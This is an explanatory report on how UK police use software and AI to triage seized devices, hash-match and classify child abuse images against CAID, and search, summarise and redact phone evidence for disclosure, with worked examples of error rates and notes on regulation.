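# AI in UK police digital forensics, disclosure and child abuse image classification

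## What happens to a device after police seize it?

Digital forensics is the work of recovering, examining and reporting data from devices so that it can be used as evidence. Small specialist teams once did this only for computers, but the work has grown now that almost every investigation involves devices such as phones, laptops and cameras. UK police use software at most stages. Some of it does a fixed task, such as copying a phone's memory or checking files against a list of known ones. Some of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples and applies them to new pictures or messages. The two kinds make different mistakes, so it matters which one a force is using.

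England and Wales have 43 local forces, and each handles devices slightly differently. Forces do most digital work in their own digital forensic units and send some to commercial laboratories. Each force's chief officer decides when and how the force uses AI, according to the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Chief officers coordinate through the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which funds the Forensic Capability Network to do technical work that each force would otherwise have to do separately. PoliceAI, a national centre launched in June 2026, tests AI tools and helps forces adopt them. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser gives policing independent scientific advice, and HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reports on how well forces perform.

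A device passes through roughly these stages. The middle column includes software that forces are still testing.

| Stage | What software can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scene or station | Screen a device for material of interest | The officer, on whether to seize or submit it |
| Queue | Suggest an order of examination (in development) | The investigator and the forensic unit |
| Copying | Unlock the device and extract its data | The examiner |
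| Processing | Match known files, sort and grade new ones | The examiner or a trained grader |
| Review | Search, classify and summarise messages | The investigator |
| File and disclosure | Summarise, help to list material, redact | The disclosure officer, then the prosecutor |

### From the scene to the queue

Suppose officers search a house and find a phone and a laptop. They can begin triage on the spot. Triage is a quick first check to decide which devices or files need full examination, and in what order. An officer connects the laptop to a screening tool, which searches its storage for certain material, and uses the result to decide whether to seize the laptop. At the police station, an officer may plug the phone into a kiosk. The Scottish Police Authority's *Cyber Kiosk Update* (2023) defines a kiosk as a desktop computer with software that lets specially trained officers view the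 data on a phone or tablet. Officers in England and Wales also use kiosks to extract data.

Jayne Meir, the NPCC's lead on digital forensics, described what happens after a seizure to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025) inquiry. An investigator decides which devices are relevant and which the digital forensics unit should examine first. A device may reach the unit some weeks after the search, or months later if a prosecutor asks for it. The unit then does its own triage to work out what information the case needs and how to extract it, and the device normally joins the work queue only after that. Forces start counting devices as "waiting" at different points in this process, so their backlogs (more than 25,000 devices nationally in 2022) are hard to compare.

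A device's priority depends on a grade. HMICFRS inspectors found in *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* (2022) that forces set the grade mainly on the facts of the case, did not always consider the victim's views, and rarely reviewed it unless an investigator asked. Meir told the Lords that in a case with 30 phones, a unit might examine ten, then another ten, and leave the last ten until just before the final charging decision.

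Part of the queue is avoidable. Meir said officers often take every device at a scene and ask the unit to examine all of them more or less at once, without deciding what evidence they want from each. *Digital Forensics within the Criminal Justice System*, by researchers at Northumbria University, also attributes some of the backlog to poor understanding of the work among non-specialists. The Forensic Capability Network's *2025/26 FCN Annual Report* cites evidence that a significant proportion of examinations contribute nothing to the outcome of an investigation. The network is developing a statistical method for choosing which devices to examine.

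### Copying, processing and review

In the unit, an examiner copies some or all of the data from each device and stores the copy in a form that allows later analysis. With a phone, the examiner may first have to get past a lock or encryption, and may also copy data from online accounts that the phone can reach. Software then converts the copied data into a form that a person can read. For example, it can turn a messaging app's database file into a list of messages with names and times. The examiner can also look for known files, read the details that a camera attaches to a photograph, or give an opinion on whether someone tried to hide data.

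After that the investigator goes through the results, usually in separate review software, to find what matters to the case. The volume of data makes this difficult. According to HMICFRS, the average smartphone held 16 gigabytes of data in 2013, while phones in 2022 could hold 128, and some had room for 130,000 images. Looking at that many images, at one per second without a break, would take 36 hours. Messages take longer to read. In one case the Forensic Capability Network tested a machine-learning tool that sorted about 6,400 messages in 90 seconds. A person reading them at ten seconds each would need almost 18 hours. That speed explains the interest in such tools, but it doesn't indicate how many relevant messages they miss.

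In December 2025 Meir told the Lords that about a third of forces had automated tools to review large amounts of material and pick out what might be criminal. Others had not deployed them, partly because of cost.

### Known files, new files and two kinds of error

A program can recognise files that police have seen before without using machine learning. It computes a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and looks for the same code on a list. For child abuse images, the main source of such lists is the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), the national store of this material. A file that matches is almost certainly a copy of one on the list. Hash matching misses newly taken photographs, which are not on any list, and the ordinary method also misses old files that have been changed even slightly, because the change produces a different hash.

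For those files police need a classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns a file to a category on the basis of patterns it learned from other files. Its answer is an estimate. Suppose the laptop holds 10,000 images, 100 of which are indecent images of children, and a classifier flags 150. Of those 150, 90 really are indecent. The other 60 are false positives, harmless pictures that the classifier flagged by mistake. The 10 indecent images it failed to flag are false negatives. Two measures follow:

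- **Recall**, the share of the relevant files that the tool finds: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- **Precision**, the share of the flagged files that are in fact relevant: 90 out of 150, or 60%.

If 40 of the 100 images were already on a list, hash matching would find those 40 and flag almost nothing else. Its precision would be close to 100% and its recall 40%.

Precision also depends on what the device contains. On a second laptop, with 10 indecent images among 10,000, the same classifier would find about 9 and still flag about 60 harmless pictures, so its precision would drop to roughly 13%. Precision measured on a test set full of illegal images is therefore a poor guide to how much checking an ordinary seized laptop will need.

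A false positive takes up a reviewer's time and may expose an innocent person to a longer investigation. Someone may catch a false negative in the forensics unit later, when they look at the copy again. A false negative at the scene can lead officers to leave the device behind, in which case there is no copy to check.

### The prosecution file and the duty to disclose

Police send the evidence to the prosecutor, usually the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides on charges in serious cases and conducts the prosecution. The evidence will include only a small part of what was on the phone, perhaps a dozen messages out of several thousand. Any other messages relevant to the case are unused material, and the law governs what happens to them.

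Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecution must give the defence any material that might reasonably be thought to weaken the prosecution case or help the accused, even if the prosecution does not plan to use it. Parliament passed the Act after disclosure failures had contributed to several well-known miscarriages of justice, as the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) recounts. If one of the unused messages suggests the suspect had lent the laptop to someone else that week, the defence should get it.

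Investigators must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect, and must record and keep relevant material. Relevant material is anything that appears to have some bearing on the offence, the person or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not affect the case. A disclosure officer examines this material and lists the unused part on two schedules, one for ordinary items and one for sensitive items. The defence normally receives only the first schedule. The prosecutor then applies the legal test for disclosure and keeps applying it as the defence sets out its case. Where necessary and lawful, someone redacts personal or sensitive details before the material goes to the defence.

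The Policing Productivity Review, cited in the government announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, estimated that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure work and case files that the CPS later marked for no further action. The government has subsidised software that redacts audio and video, paid for trials of AI summaries of case files, and made "disclosure assistants" one of PoliceAI's first priorities. In July 2026 it published wider plans for reform. People with statutory duties remain responsible for them, whatever software they use.

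Triage can conflict with disclosure. At the Lords hearing, Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, asked whether forces search for material that clears a suspect as well as material that incriminates. "Absolutely," Meir replied, but she added that the first aim is to separate quickly the devices that hold material of interest, such as child abuse images, from those that do not. That order is reasonable, but "nothing found" refers only to what the tool was set to find, so a laptop with no illegal images on it may still hold a message that supports the suspect's account.

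### What the Forensic Science Regulator requires

The Forensic Science Regulator sets and enforces quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales. The current version of the Regulator's statutory code, *Forensic science activities* (2025), came into force in October 2025 and applies to anyone who does the work it defines, including a police officer with no forensic job title. The code has two main requirements for work on data from phones, computers and other storage devices. A unit must validate its methods by testing them to show they are fit for purpose and to find their limits. It must also be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which assesses units against that standard and the code. Accreditation covers named activities, so a unit may hold it for one kind of examination but not another.

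Failure to comply with the code does not automatically make evidence inadmissible. A practitioner who writes a report for use as evidence must declare whether the work complied. According to the Forensic Capability Network's *Declaration Guidance Version 3* (2026), the declaration is meant to help courts see the risks in the evidence and assess whether to admit it. The Regulator can also investigate, issue a compliance notice or seek an injunction where work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or to the course of justice.

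The code covers screening a device with an off-the-shelf tool and hash matching. It does not cover an investigator reading messages or looking at photographs in approved review software, provided the investigator does not interpret the technical data around that content. Manual grading of indecent images is also excluded. Forces now want to use AI for both reviewing and grading, and it is unclear whether the code would cover that use. The Regulator's specialist group on digital forensics discussed AI review tools in February 2026. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's note of that *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026), one member warned that suppliers were offering police large amounts of new technology without enough testing. Members also heard that forces sometimes spend more effort on validation than the risk justifies. Both complaints can be true, since forces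 have often repeated one another's tests of familiar tools. The Forensic Capability Network now shares some of that work.

In May, members of the group thought a tool that sorts files into categories was easier to assess than one that answers open questions, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's note of the *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026). A tester can count a classifier's errors, as in the laptop example, but people may disagree about what counts as an error in a written summary. The group also wanted a record of prompts, outputs and later decisions, so that the defence and the courts could examine how police had used a tool. It acknowledged that it knew little about how forensic units were using AI.

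Compliance is strongest inside the units and much weaker at the front line. Paul Gibson, the NPCC's forensics lead, told the Lords that compliance was high in examining phones and hard disks and lower in some other areas, but he gave no percentages. As of May 2026, no force was accredited for digital work at scenes. The specialist group noted that some officers were using triage tools outside accredited settings, often without consistent standards, training or maintenance, and that kiosks were also widely used without consistent standards.

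The proposed remedy is a triage framework, which Meir described to the Lords as a way to satisfy the Regulator while letting a broad range of officers and staff continue this work. The code already allows something similar for CCTV, where staff follow agreed practices and basic governance rules but do not need full laboratory accreditation. Very large numbers of officers use these tools, and forces could hardly run every police station as a laboratory. However, the framework would apply lighter checks at the stage where a missed file is hardest to recover.

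An NPCC-linked working group on kiosks and triage had produced a draft by February 2026, and the Regulator's group sent it for detailed review. Members wanted to know what counts as triage, how officers should interpret a result and how triage relates to a full examination. In May they were still discussing a possible framework for scenes and kiosks, and said they preferred the word "screening" because forces use "triage" to mean many things. Any change to the code would probably have to wait for a third version, which could come in 2027.

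### Scotland and Northern Ireland

The Regulator's code does not apply in either place. Scotland has a single police force and its own disclosure law, in the Criminal Justice and Licensing (Scotland) Act 2010. It also has a more uniform route to examination. Police Scotland's *Digital Device Examination Request Form (ERF) Flow Process* requires an officer to send a request to a supervisor, who forwards it to a trained kiosk operator if the device needs triage. If the kiosk shows evidence, the device goes to a digital forensic hub, where specialists recover the material in a form suitable for court. If it shows none, police can return the device to its owner unless they need it for something else, such as fingerprints, according to Police Scotland's *Cyber Kiosk FAQs*. The kiosk keeps no copy in either case. Scotland has had kiosks since 2018, but the Scottish Police Authority's *Improving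 current capability* still lists laboratory automation as a proposal that would bring the force into line with others in the UK.

In Northern Ireland the 1996 Act does apply, in modified form, so the basic disclosure duty is close to that in England and Wales.

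## How does software find and grade child abuse images, and how accurate is it?

Much of the software that UK police use on child abuse images depends on the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID). The database provides lists of known files, and the makers of at least one classifier trained their model on its images. A mistake in CAID can therefore affect several tools.

### What CAID holds and how an image gets its grade

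CAID went live in December 2014, and all UK territorial forces and the National Crime Agency now use it, according to the Home Office's *Child abuse image database (CAID)* (2024). The NPCC is responsible for the data, together with Police Scotland and the Police Service of Northern Ireland. According to a privacy notice by Harrison (2023), in *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) innovation lab*, the images come from devices that UK police seize, from police abroad, and from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a non-profit that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it. The notice states that CAID also stores hashes, grades, case references and details of victims.

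Published figures for the size of CAID differ widely. In 2019 the Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* put it at 13 million images, growing by half a million every two months. Police Professional's *CAID*, an article on the database's first five years, gave 8.3 million, while Manx Radio's *It's hoped change will also speed up prosecutions* gives 182 million. At the 2019 rate, CAID would now hold about 34 million. Either growth has accelerated sharply or the figures count different things, perhaps unique images in one case and hashes in another.

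Officers grade images because courts sentence more heavily for the worst ones. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal and sadism, as the IWF's *Severity of Images* sets out. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers every other indecent image. Before choosing a category, a grader must decide whether the picture shows someone under 18 and whether it is indecent.

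Officers in different forces used to grade the same pictures repeatedly. CAID now records the grade each force gives an image. Once three forces have given the same grade, it becomes a "trusted grade", and an officer who finds that image on another device doesn't need to grade it again. Lord Justice Fulford, then Senior Presiding Judge, explained the system to the courts in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Better Case Management (BCM) Newsletter* (2016).

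Three matching CAID grades are better evidence if each officer graded without seeing the others' answers. Fulford called the gradings separate but did not say whether a later grader could see the earlier ones. Rottier (2025) tested what difference this makes in a master's thesis, *Beyond Accuracy*. Two Dutch police raters classified 2,031 items, and they agreed on 89.4% when they voted blind and on 97.1% when they could see earlier votes. Some of that rise may be useful, since an earlier vote can draw attention to a detail.

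The IWF also grades CAID images and is the only body outside law enforcement with access to them. The IWF says its 11 graders and five quality-assurance staff had graded more than 2.8 million hashes of criminal imagery by the end of 2024. They also record details such as the victim's estimated age.

### Matching known files

Hash matching is the simplest use of CAID. If a file on the copied drive matches one on the CAID list, the software returns the grade already on record. One force told the Home Office that a case with 10,000 images used to take up to three days to review and now takes an hour "after matching images against CAID". This is the most concrete time saving in the Home Office's account of CAID. It did not come from machine learning, although the account also lists artificial intelligence among the database's benefits.

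A match is not evidence that the original grade was right. If three forces gave an image the same wrong grade, the software would repeat that grade in every later case involving the image until someone challenged it.

### Scanning a device in minutes or seconds

In 2016 police recovered an average of 11 storage devices each time they carried out a warrant for indecent images, so it helps to identify the relevant ones quickly. In 2019 the Home Office announced three tools, including a "fast-forensic" scanner that checks a device for images already in CAID. It said the scanner would process a one-terabyte drive in 30 minutes, which had previously taken up to 24 hours. Police now have the CAID Contraband Filter, which also looks for known images and can give officers evidence in time for a suspect's first interview.

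Scans at the border are faster still, taking about 15 seconds according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under the Act, a Border Force officer who reasonably suspects that a traveller's device holds child abuse material can require the traveller to unlock it for a scan. The software looks only for files that are in CAID and downloads nothing. If it finds one, it alerts the officer without showing the image. A traveller who refuses to unlock the device without reasonable cause commits an offence, and officers can seize the device for a full examination.

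The government's published evidence for these scans comes from trials in which travellers could refuse, and about 20% did. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70% of them (about 31) yielded "actionable intelligence". A third of that intelligence, from about 10 devices, concerned child protection. The factsheet does not define "actionable intelligence" or give the number of CAID alerts. It also reports no comparison with full examinations, so readers cannot work out from these figures how often a 15-second scan misses a known file.

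The scan also shares the main limit of hash matching. The government accepts that it would miss images that an abuser had made but that were not yet in CAID. These are the most likely to show a child who is still in danger.

### Grading images that no one has graded before

A classifier finds new images. Developers train it on many images that officers have already graded by category. For each image, the model produces a score for every category, and the training program compares these scores with the officers' grade and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times.

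The training set also needs legal pictures, including some that resemble illegal ones. Police run a secure facility in London, the Innovation Lab, to develop and test such tools. Its staff use a selection of CAID images and what they call "distraction data", which includes adult pornography bought from commercial suppliers.

The 2019 announcement included a classifier that would sort images before officers saw them. Officers at the time graded up to 200 images an hour, and the Home Office expected the tool to raise this to 2,000. Officers would still have to look at the images, so the forecast was for their speed when using the software. The Home Office gave no error rate with it.

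Roke, a British engineering company, now sells a classifier under the name of Vigil AI, one of the three firms behind the 2019 tools. Roke's datasheet, *Vigil AI CAID Classifier* (2025), gives a top speed of 1.44 million images an hour, or 400 a second, with a graphics processor. Without one, a PC processes 10 to 100 a second. The software sorts pictures into six groups. Three are grades of abuse material that appear to correspond to Categories A, B and C, and the others are "indicative" images, legal adult pornography and harmless pictures. Roke calls the results "highly accurate", but the datasheet's accuracy row contains only "Please contact for details."

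Neither Roke's datasheet nor the Home Office's descriptions of CAID gives an error rate for the classifier, overall or by category, age, sex or skin tone. Police may well have better figures than the public does. Harrison says Innovation Lab staff test products on CAID images, with the supplier's help, and write a report that can go to suppliers, forces and the Home Office.

A single overall figure would not be enough anyway, because a model can score well on average while performing badly on a group that makes up a small part of the test. Gutfeter et al. (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, built a research classifier from a different collection. One of their classes had fewer than 50 examples and another had about 250, and some ages and one sex appeared far more often than others. They made sure each test set included every age and sex group.

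Other CAID tools help police identify people and places. They compare faces, objects and school uniforms across images, or look for pictures with matching backgrounds, which may show the same room. The results are leads for an investigator to check. The Home Office publishes no figures on how often they are right.

### What an error rate would mean in a real case

The figures in this example are invented because real ones are missing. Suppose a laptop holds 100,000 images, of which 500 are illegal. A classifier finds 95% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 2% of the legal ones.

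| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal images | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Legal images | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 flagged images are illegal, so precision is about 19%. Most alerts are false, even though both error rates seem low, because there are 199 legal images for every illegal one.

This may be acceptable for triage, where the officer wants to know whether the laptop deserves a full examination and could find out from a quick look through the flagged images. At the 2019 rate of 200 images an hour, a person would need 500 hours to grade every image on the laptop and about 12 hours to grade the ones the classifier flagged.

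For a charge or a sentence, however, the prosecution has to be right about the particular images it relies on, and 1,990 of the flagged images are legal. The sentence also depends on the category, and recall and precision as calculated here do not measure how often a classifier mistakes Category B images for Category A. The 25 missed images are not necessarily the least important, since one of them could be the only new picture of a child whom police have not yet found.

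Precision depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, there would be 199 false alarms and precision would rise to about 70%. Hash matching lowers the classifier's precision, because the more known illegal images CAID recognises, the fewer are left for the classifier to find. At the 2% rate, if hash matching had already picked out 300 of the 500 illegal images, the classifier would find 190 of the remaining 200 and still raise about 1,990 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 9%.

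### How often human graders agree

Developers train a classifier on images that people have graded, and testers check its results against human grades. "95% recall" therefore means that the classifier found 95% of the images that people had judged illegal. The reliability of that figure depends on how consistently people grade the images.

People identify child abuse images less consistently than the headline agreement percentages suggest. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017) asked one researcher and four employees of a UK police force to decide which images from a closed case were indecent images of children. Each pair of coders judged between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same images and agreed on 87% to 95% of them. But most of the images were harmless and easy to agree on. On the illegal images, agreement was only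 30% to 60%. Kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Only four of the ten pairs met the study's threshold for acceptable agreement.

None of the four police employees graded such images in their current jobs. A later study, *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021), used five analysts who did so every day. They graded about 100 images, and their agreement on Categories A, B and C was very high (kappa 0.91). Experience partly explains the difference, but the task was also easier in one respect, because the head of the unit had picked the images from closed cases and the analysts put nearly all of them in one of the three illegal categories. The study therefore tested whether analysts agree on how serious an illegal image is,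 and provides much less evidence on whether they agree on which images are illegal.

Judging age is the main difficulty. The same five analysts' estimates for a single image typically differed by four or five years, and in one case by 14. This matters little when the child is obviously very young, but with teenagers it can decide whether the image is illegal. One analyst said he found it hard to classify anyone who looked 15 or older as a child, because a jury would also have to be confident. All five found boys and children from non-White ethnic groups harder to judge. One thought this was probably because most of the images they see show White girls.

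These findings suggest which images a classifier is likely to get wrong. If graders tend to leave out older teenagers when in doubt, a model trained on their grades will probably do the same. If CAID contains fewer pictures of boys and of non-White children, the model has fewer examples of them to learn from, and the labels on those examples may be less reliable. Nobody outside the programme can check whether this happens with the Vigil AI classifier, because the figures needed are not public.

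The choice of test images can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Graders often disagree about borderline images, so these are the least likely to receive three matching grades. A test that used only trusted grades would leave many of them out. After reviewing CAID material, the IWF created a separate "exploitative" class for borderline images that raise real concern but do not meet the legal definition.

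### What officers must still view, and what courts accept

Courts already accept existing grades without an officer in the case grading the images again, provided that people assigned the original grades. In the process Fulford described in 2016 for low-risk offenders, the police send a short report with a schedule of images and typically about three examples from each category. The judge can pass sentence without seeing the images if the defence accepts the grading, but the court gets them if the defence disputes it. Reeds Solicitors' *How Indecent Images Are Defined and Categorised* notes that defence lawyers can also instruct their own expert to challenge a category.

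In 2019 the Home Office said it was discussing with senior judges how prosecutions might use grades assigned by software. Neither side appears to have announced a result, and later official statements suggest that little has changed. Harrison wrote in December 2023 that there were no plans for fully automated decisions on CAID, and in 2024 the Home Office described the classifier as a tool "to assist grading of images by trained officers". An officer is therefore still expected to look at new images before they count towards a case.

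Training for grading images varies. Fulford said no officer would have access to CAID without completing the College of Policing's course on grading. West Midlands Police said in *Grading of IIoC (1544A/22)* that staff in its online child exploitation team train as detectives but may begin viewing images before they finish, and that some have also done the National Crime Agency's training for graders.

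The welfare case for reducing how much of this material people view is strong. *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, a study of UK staff who see it daily, is subtitled "you cannot unsee the darker side of life". Hash matching helps because nobody has to grade a known image again. The benefit of a classifier is less obvious. In the laptop example, it would spare an officer more than 97,000 pictures, but nearly all of those are harmless, and the officer would still have to view the 475 illegal images it flagged. Sorting may let officers work faster and prepare for the worst batches, but the number of abuse images they see will fall much further only if courts accept grades that no person has checked.

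### What AI-generated images change

Abuse images made with AI are illegal in the UK, and the 2026 Act also makes it an offence to possess or supply a model adapted to produce them. The IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Videos have increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). These figures cover only what the IWF found online, where AI material is still a small share of the total, and do not measure how much of it is on devices that UK police seize.

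Hash matching cannot find a newly generated image until someone has graded it and added it to CAID, so more of the work falls to classifiers and officers. A classifier may be able to grade the severity of a realistic fake as it would a photograph, but police also need to know whether a real child is at risk. Fortune (2026) reported that AI imagery makes this much harder to establish. IWF analysts often cannot tell AI-generated images from photographs by eye, and sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never took place. Roke's datasheet lists no separate category for AI-generated images.

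Face matching also becomes less reliable as evidence of what happened. Offenders make AI models that reproduce the faces of known victims, so a correct match may identify a real child who was never in the scene. That child is still a victim of the image, but officers could spend time investigating an assault that did not happen instead of looking for a child in a genuine photograph.

### PoliceAI's image-grading project

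When PoliceAI launched in June 2026, its projects included technology to identify and categorise child sexual abuse images. The aims are to reduce officers' exposure to such material and speed up investigations, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The announcement names no supplier, gives no error rates and does not say whether the project will replace the existing CAID classifier, improve it or bring it to more forces.

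The NPCC said human judgement would remain central, which fits the Home Office's description of the current classifier. The NPCC also promised a public register of police AI, with a first version due in autumn 2026. PoliceAI's interim director, Alex Murray, said the centre would explain how it evaluates its tools. For image grading, a useful register entry would give recall and false alarm rates for each category and for different ages, sexes and skin tones, measured on the mix of pictures officers find on ordinary seized devices.

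## How is AI used to search, summarise and redact other digital evidence, and what can it miss?

Most of what police copy from a phone is ordinary material such as messages, call records, photographs and locations. There is no national list of known files for it, as there is for child abuse images in CAID, and what counts as relevant changes from case to case. A message reading "home by eight" would be irrelevant to most investigations but could support an alibi in one. Software can help investigators search this material, staff redact it, and the disclosure officer list unused material.

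### Searching and linking phone data

Some searching needs no machine learning. An investigator can look for a word, filter messages by date, link two phones that hold the same number, or map a phone's movements from the masts it connected to. These methods apply only the criteria the investigator sets, so a search for "cocaine" finds every message containing that word but misses messages that only call it "snow".

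Machine learning helps when the investigator doesn't know the exact words to look for. An image classifier tags photographs and videos by what they show. For text, a model turns each message into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and the software uses these to group the messages. Speech recognition turns voice notes into text, and translation software turns messages in other languages into English. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce language, can then summarise a conversation or answer questions about it. Usually, software first picks out the passages that seem closest to the question and the model then writes an answer from them, so the answer can't include anything the software overlooked.

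Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells several tools of this kind. Its Analytics Enterprise system tagged images for nudity, drugs and weapons, and combined data from several phones to show when their owners were in the same place. Scottish Legal News' *UK police forces spark privacy concerns over use of AI* reported that Cellebrite said it was working with a dozen UK forces but named only the Metropolitan Police. The article was written soon after several rape trials had collapsed over undisclosed digital evidence.

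Guardian Investigate, one of Cellebrite's newer products, holds all the data from a case on a cloud platform and looks for patterns, such as two people in regular contact who suddenly stop talking, or witness statements that contradict each other. Genesis, another new product, offers similar analysis through a chat window to organisations that keep their data in-house. Cellebrite claims that Genesis found evidence of a planned terrorist attack in Australia in three minutes, and that an analyst would take two to three weeks to do the same. A Texas sheriff's office that piloted Guardian Investigate made similar claims about a phone with 200,000 messages. Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer 'near-real-time' analysis of data from seized mobile phones* reports both examples, but gives no error rates and names no UK force that uses either product.

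Police and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, are also developing tools that will let investigators use AI on data from phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

Cellebrite says analysts can check its AI by opening the source evidence behind a result. Peter Sommer, a forensic expert familiar with the technology, told Computer Weekly that such checks are essential for the evidence to stand up in court. They will catch an answer that the evidence doesn't support, but not a message that the software left out, because no result links to it.

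### What a search can miss

Researchers who built RIME, an open-source phone tool, found it hard to train a classifier to pick out messages "of evidentiary interest". Webb, Fitzroy-Dale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Responsible AI in Policing* that people rarely mention crimes explicitly and instead use slang and emojis. Slang varies by region, so a model trained on one region's language may be unfair or unreliable elsewhere. Privacy rules also limit researchers' access to real phone data, and invented messages may be a poor substitute.

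In disclosure, missing a relevant message is more serious than wrongly flagging an irrelevant one, because a miss can help convict an innocent person, while a wrong flag wastes a few seconds of someone's time. Messages that help the defence may also be harder to find, because they need not mention a crime. For example, a classifier trained to spot drug dealing would probably not flag "home by eight", even if that message supported an alibi.

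Suppose a phone holds 200,000 messages, of which 400 matter to the case. A tool returns 10,000 messages, including 360 of the 400, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 3.6%. At ten seconds a message, an investigator could read everything the tool returned in about 28 hours, compared with 556 hours for all the messages on the phone. The low precision is tolerable, but the 40 relevant messages the tool missed are a problem because nobody plans to read the 190,000 it left out.

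The investigator could check a random sample of the discarded messages. Reading 1,500 would take about four hours, but only one discarded message in 4,750 matters, so there is about a 73% chance that the sample would contain none of the 40. If it contained none, the investigator could conclude only that the tool had missed no more than about 380 messages, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it had missed that many, it would have found fewer than half of the messages that mattered. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40, the investigator would need to read about 13,700 discarded messages, which would take longer than reading everything the tool returned.

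A targeted search can do better than a random one. If the suspect says he was at his mother's house that evening, searching his messages to her might settle the matter in minutes, but someone has to know his account and be willing to run the search.

Human reviewers can also miss evidence. Liam Allan's trial for rape collapsed in December 2017 after the prosecution handed over messages from the complainant's phone that undermined the case against him. Police already had a copy of the phone's data, but the officer who reviewed it had not picked out those messages. Webb and colleagues cite the case as an example of what can happen when police do not analyse phone data properly. Allan has since set up a support group for people who say they are falsely accused. He told Channel 4 News that many of them say the evidence that would clear them is on a phone, according to The Justice Gap's *Police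 have digital backlog of more than 20,000 devices*.

AI could make disclosure safer if it finds messages that a tired officer would miss. To test this, researchers would have to give the same messages to officers with and without the tool and count what each group missed. The published results are mostly about speed.

### How accurate the tools have been in tests

Researchers at the Korean National Police Agency tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 could separate messages about drugs from those that used drug terms as metaphors. The test used more than 140,000 anonymised messages from phones seized in drug investigations. *Innovations in Natural Language Processing*, an article in a UK police science magazine, reports that GPT-4o had the best recall and that a system combining all three models had "exceptional precision" and invented little. The article gives no percentages, and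 high precision alone doesn't show how many relevant messages the system missed. All three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

One UK trial does give a figure for recall. DRAGON-Spotter, which Swansea University developed and tested with West Mercia Police, looks for signs of grooming in messages sent to children. It finds 82% of sexual language, so it misses nearly one mention in five. These misses matter less for the tool's main purpose, because it scores whole conversations and a groomer is likely to use sexual language several times. If each miss is independent, the chance of missing all of three mentions is less than 1%. A miss matters more in disclosure, which can depend on a single message.

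The Forensic Capability Network and the University of Warwick tested models for detecting threatening and abusive language towards women and girls. In one test, a model took just over a minute to find three aggressive phrases in 456 messages, about 21 times faster than an average investigator. Three phrases are too few to estimate what share of such phrases the model would miss, and the team used synthetic messages. The project has since added a model for drugs, and a digital forensics unit in Stafford is testing it.

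Errors can also build up when one tool feeds another. For example, software might transcribe a voice note in another language, translate it, sort it into a category and then summarise the category. If each step preserves a crucial detail 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the detail survives all four only 81% of the time. A Northumbria University team warned of this in June 2026 after mapping 70 AI tools across policing and the courts in England and Wales, 27 of them in live use. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) also reports that human oversight often exists in name only, and that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy, so its rare errors get through. The team's mapping and interviews can identify these problems but not measure how often they happen.

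### Redacting text, audio and video

Redaction software for text combines older methods with machine learning. Simple rules can find phone numbers and email addresses because these follow fixed patterns. Names have no fixed pattern, so the software looks for them using named entity recognition, a machine-learning method that labels words as people, places or organisations. A member of staff should then check the marked passages before the software removes them.

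To redact audio, the software produces a timed transcript, finds the names in it and mutes those parts of the recording. For video, it detects faces, number plates or screens, follows them from frame to frame and blurs them. It can fail to mute a name if the transcript contains an error, or fail to blur a face that turns away.

Redaction can fail by removing too little. If software finds 99% of the 300 personal details in a file, it misses three, and one could be a victim's new address. Names are especially difficult because the same person may appear as "Bob", "B" and "Robert". RIME replaces each name with a consistent substitute so that a reader can follow a conversation without knowing who is in it, but Webb and colleagues found it challenging to handle these variants. They also tried language models small enough to run on their own computers, which did worse than named entity recognition.

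Redaction software can also remove too much. Suppose a message shows that the suspect lent his laptop to a friend, and the software blacks out the friend's name. The prosecutor may not realise that the message points to another suspect, and the defence may not know what to ask for. This error is harder to notice than a missed redaction, such as an exposed address, because the reader cannot see what is under the black box.

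Police still have to redact files before sending them to the CPS for a charging decision. Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister who reviewed disclosure for the government, suggested considering a "data bubble" in which police could share unredacted material with prosecutors at that stage. The Home Office replied that this would require significant and unprecedented changes to the law, including the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the common law on privacy and confidentiality.

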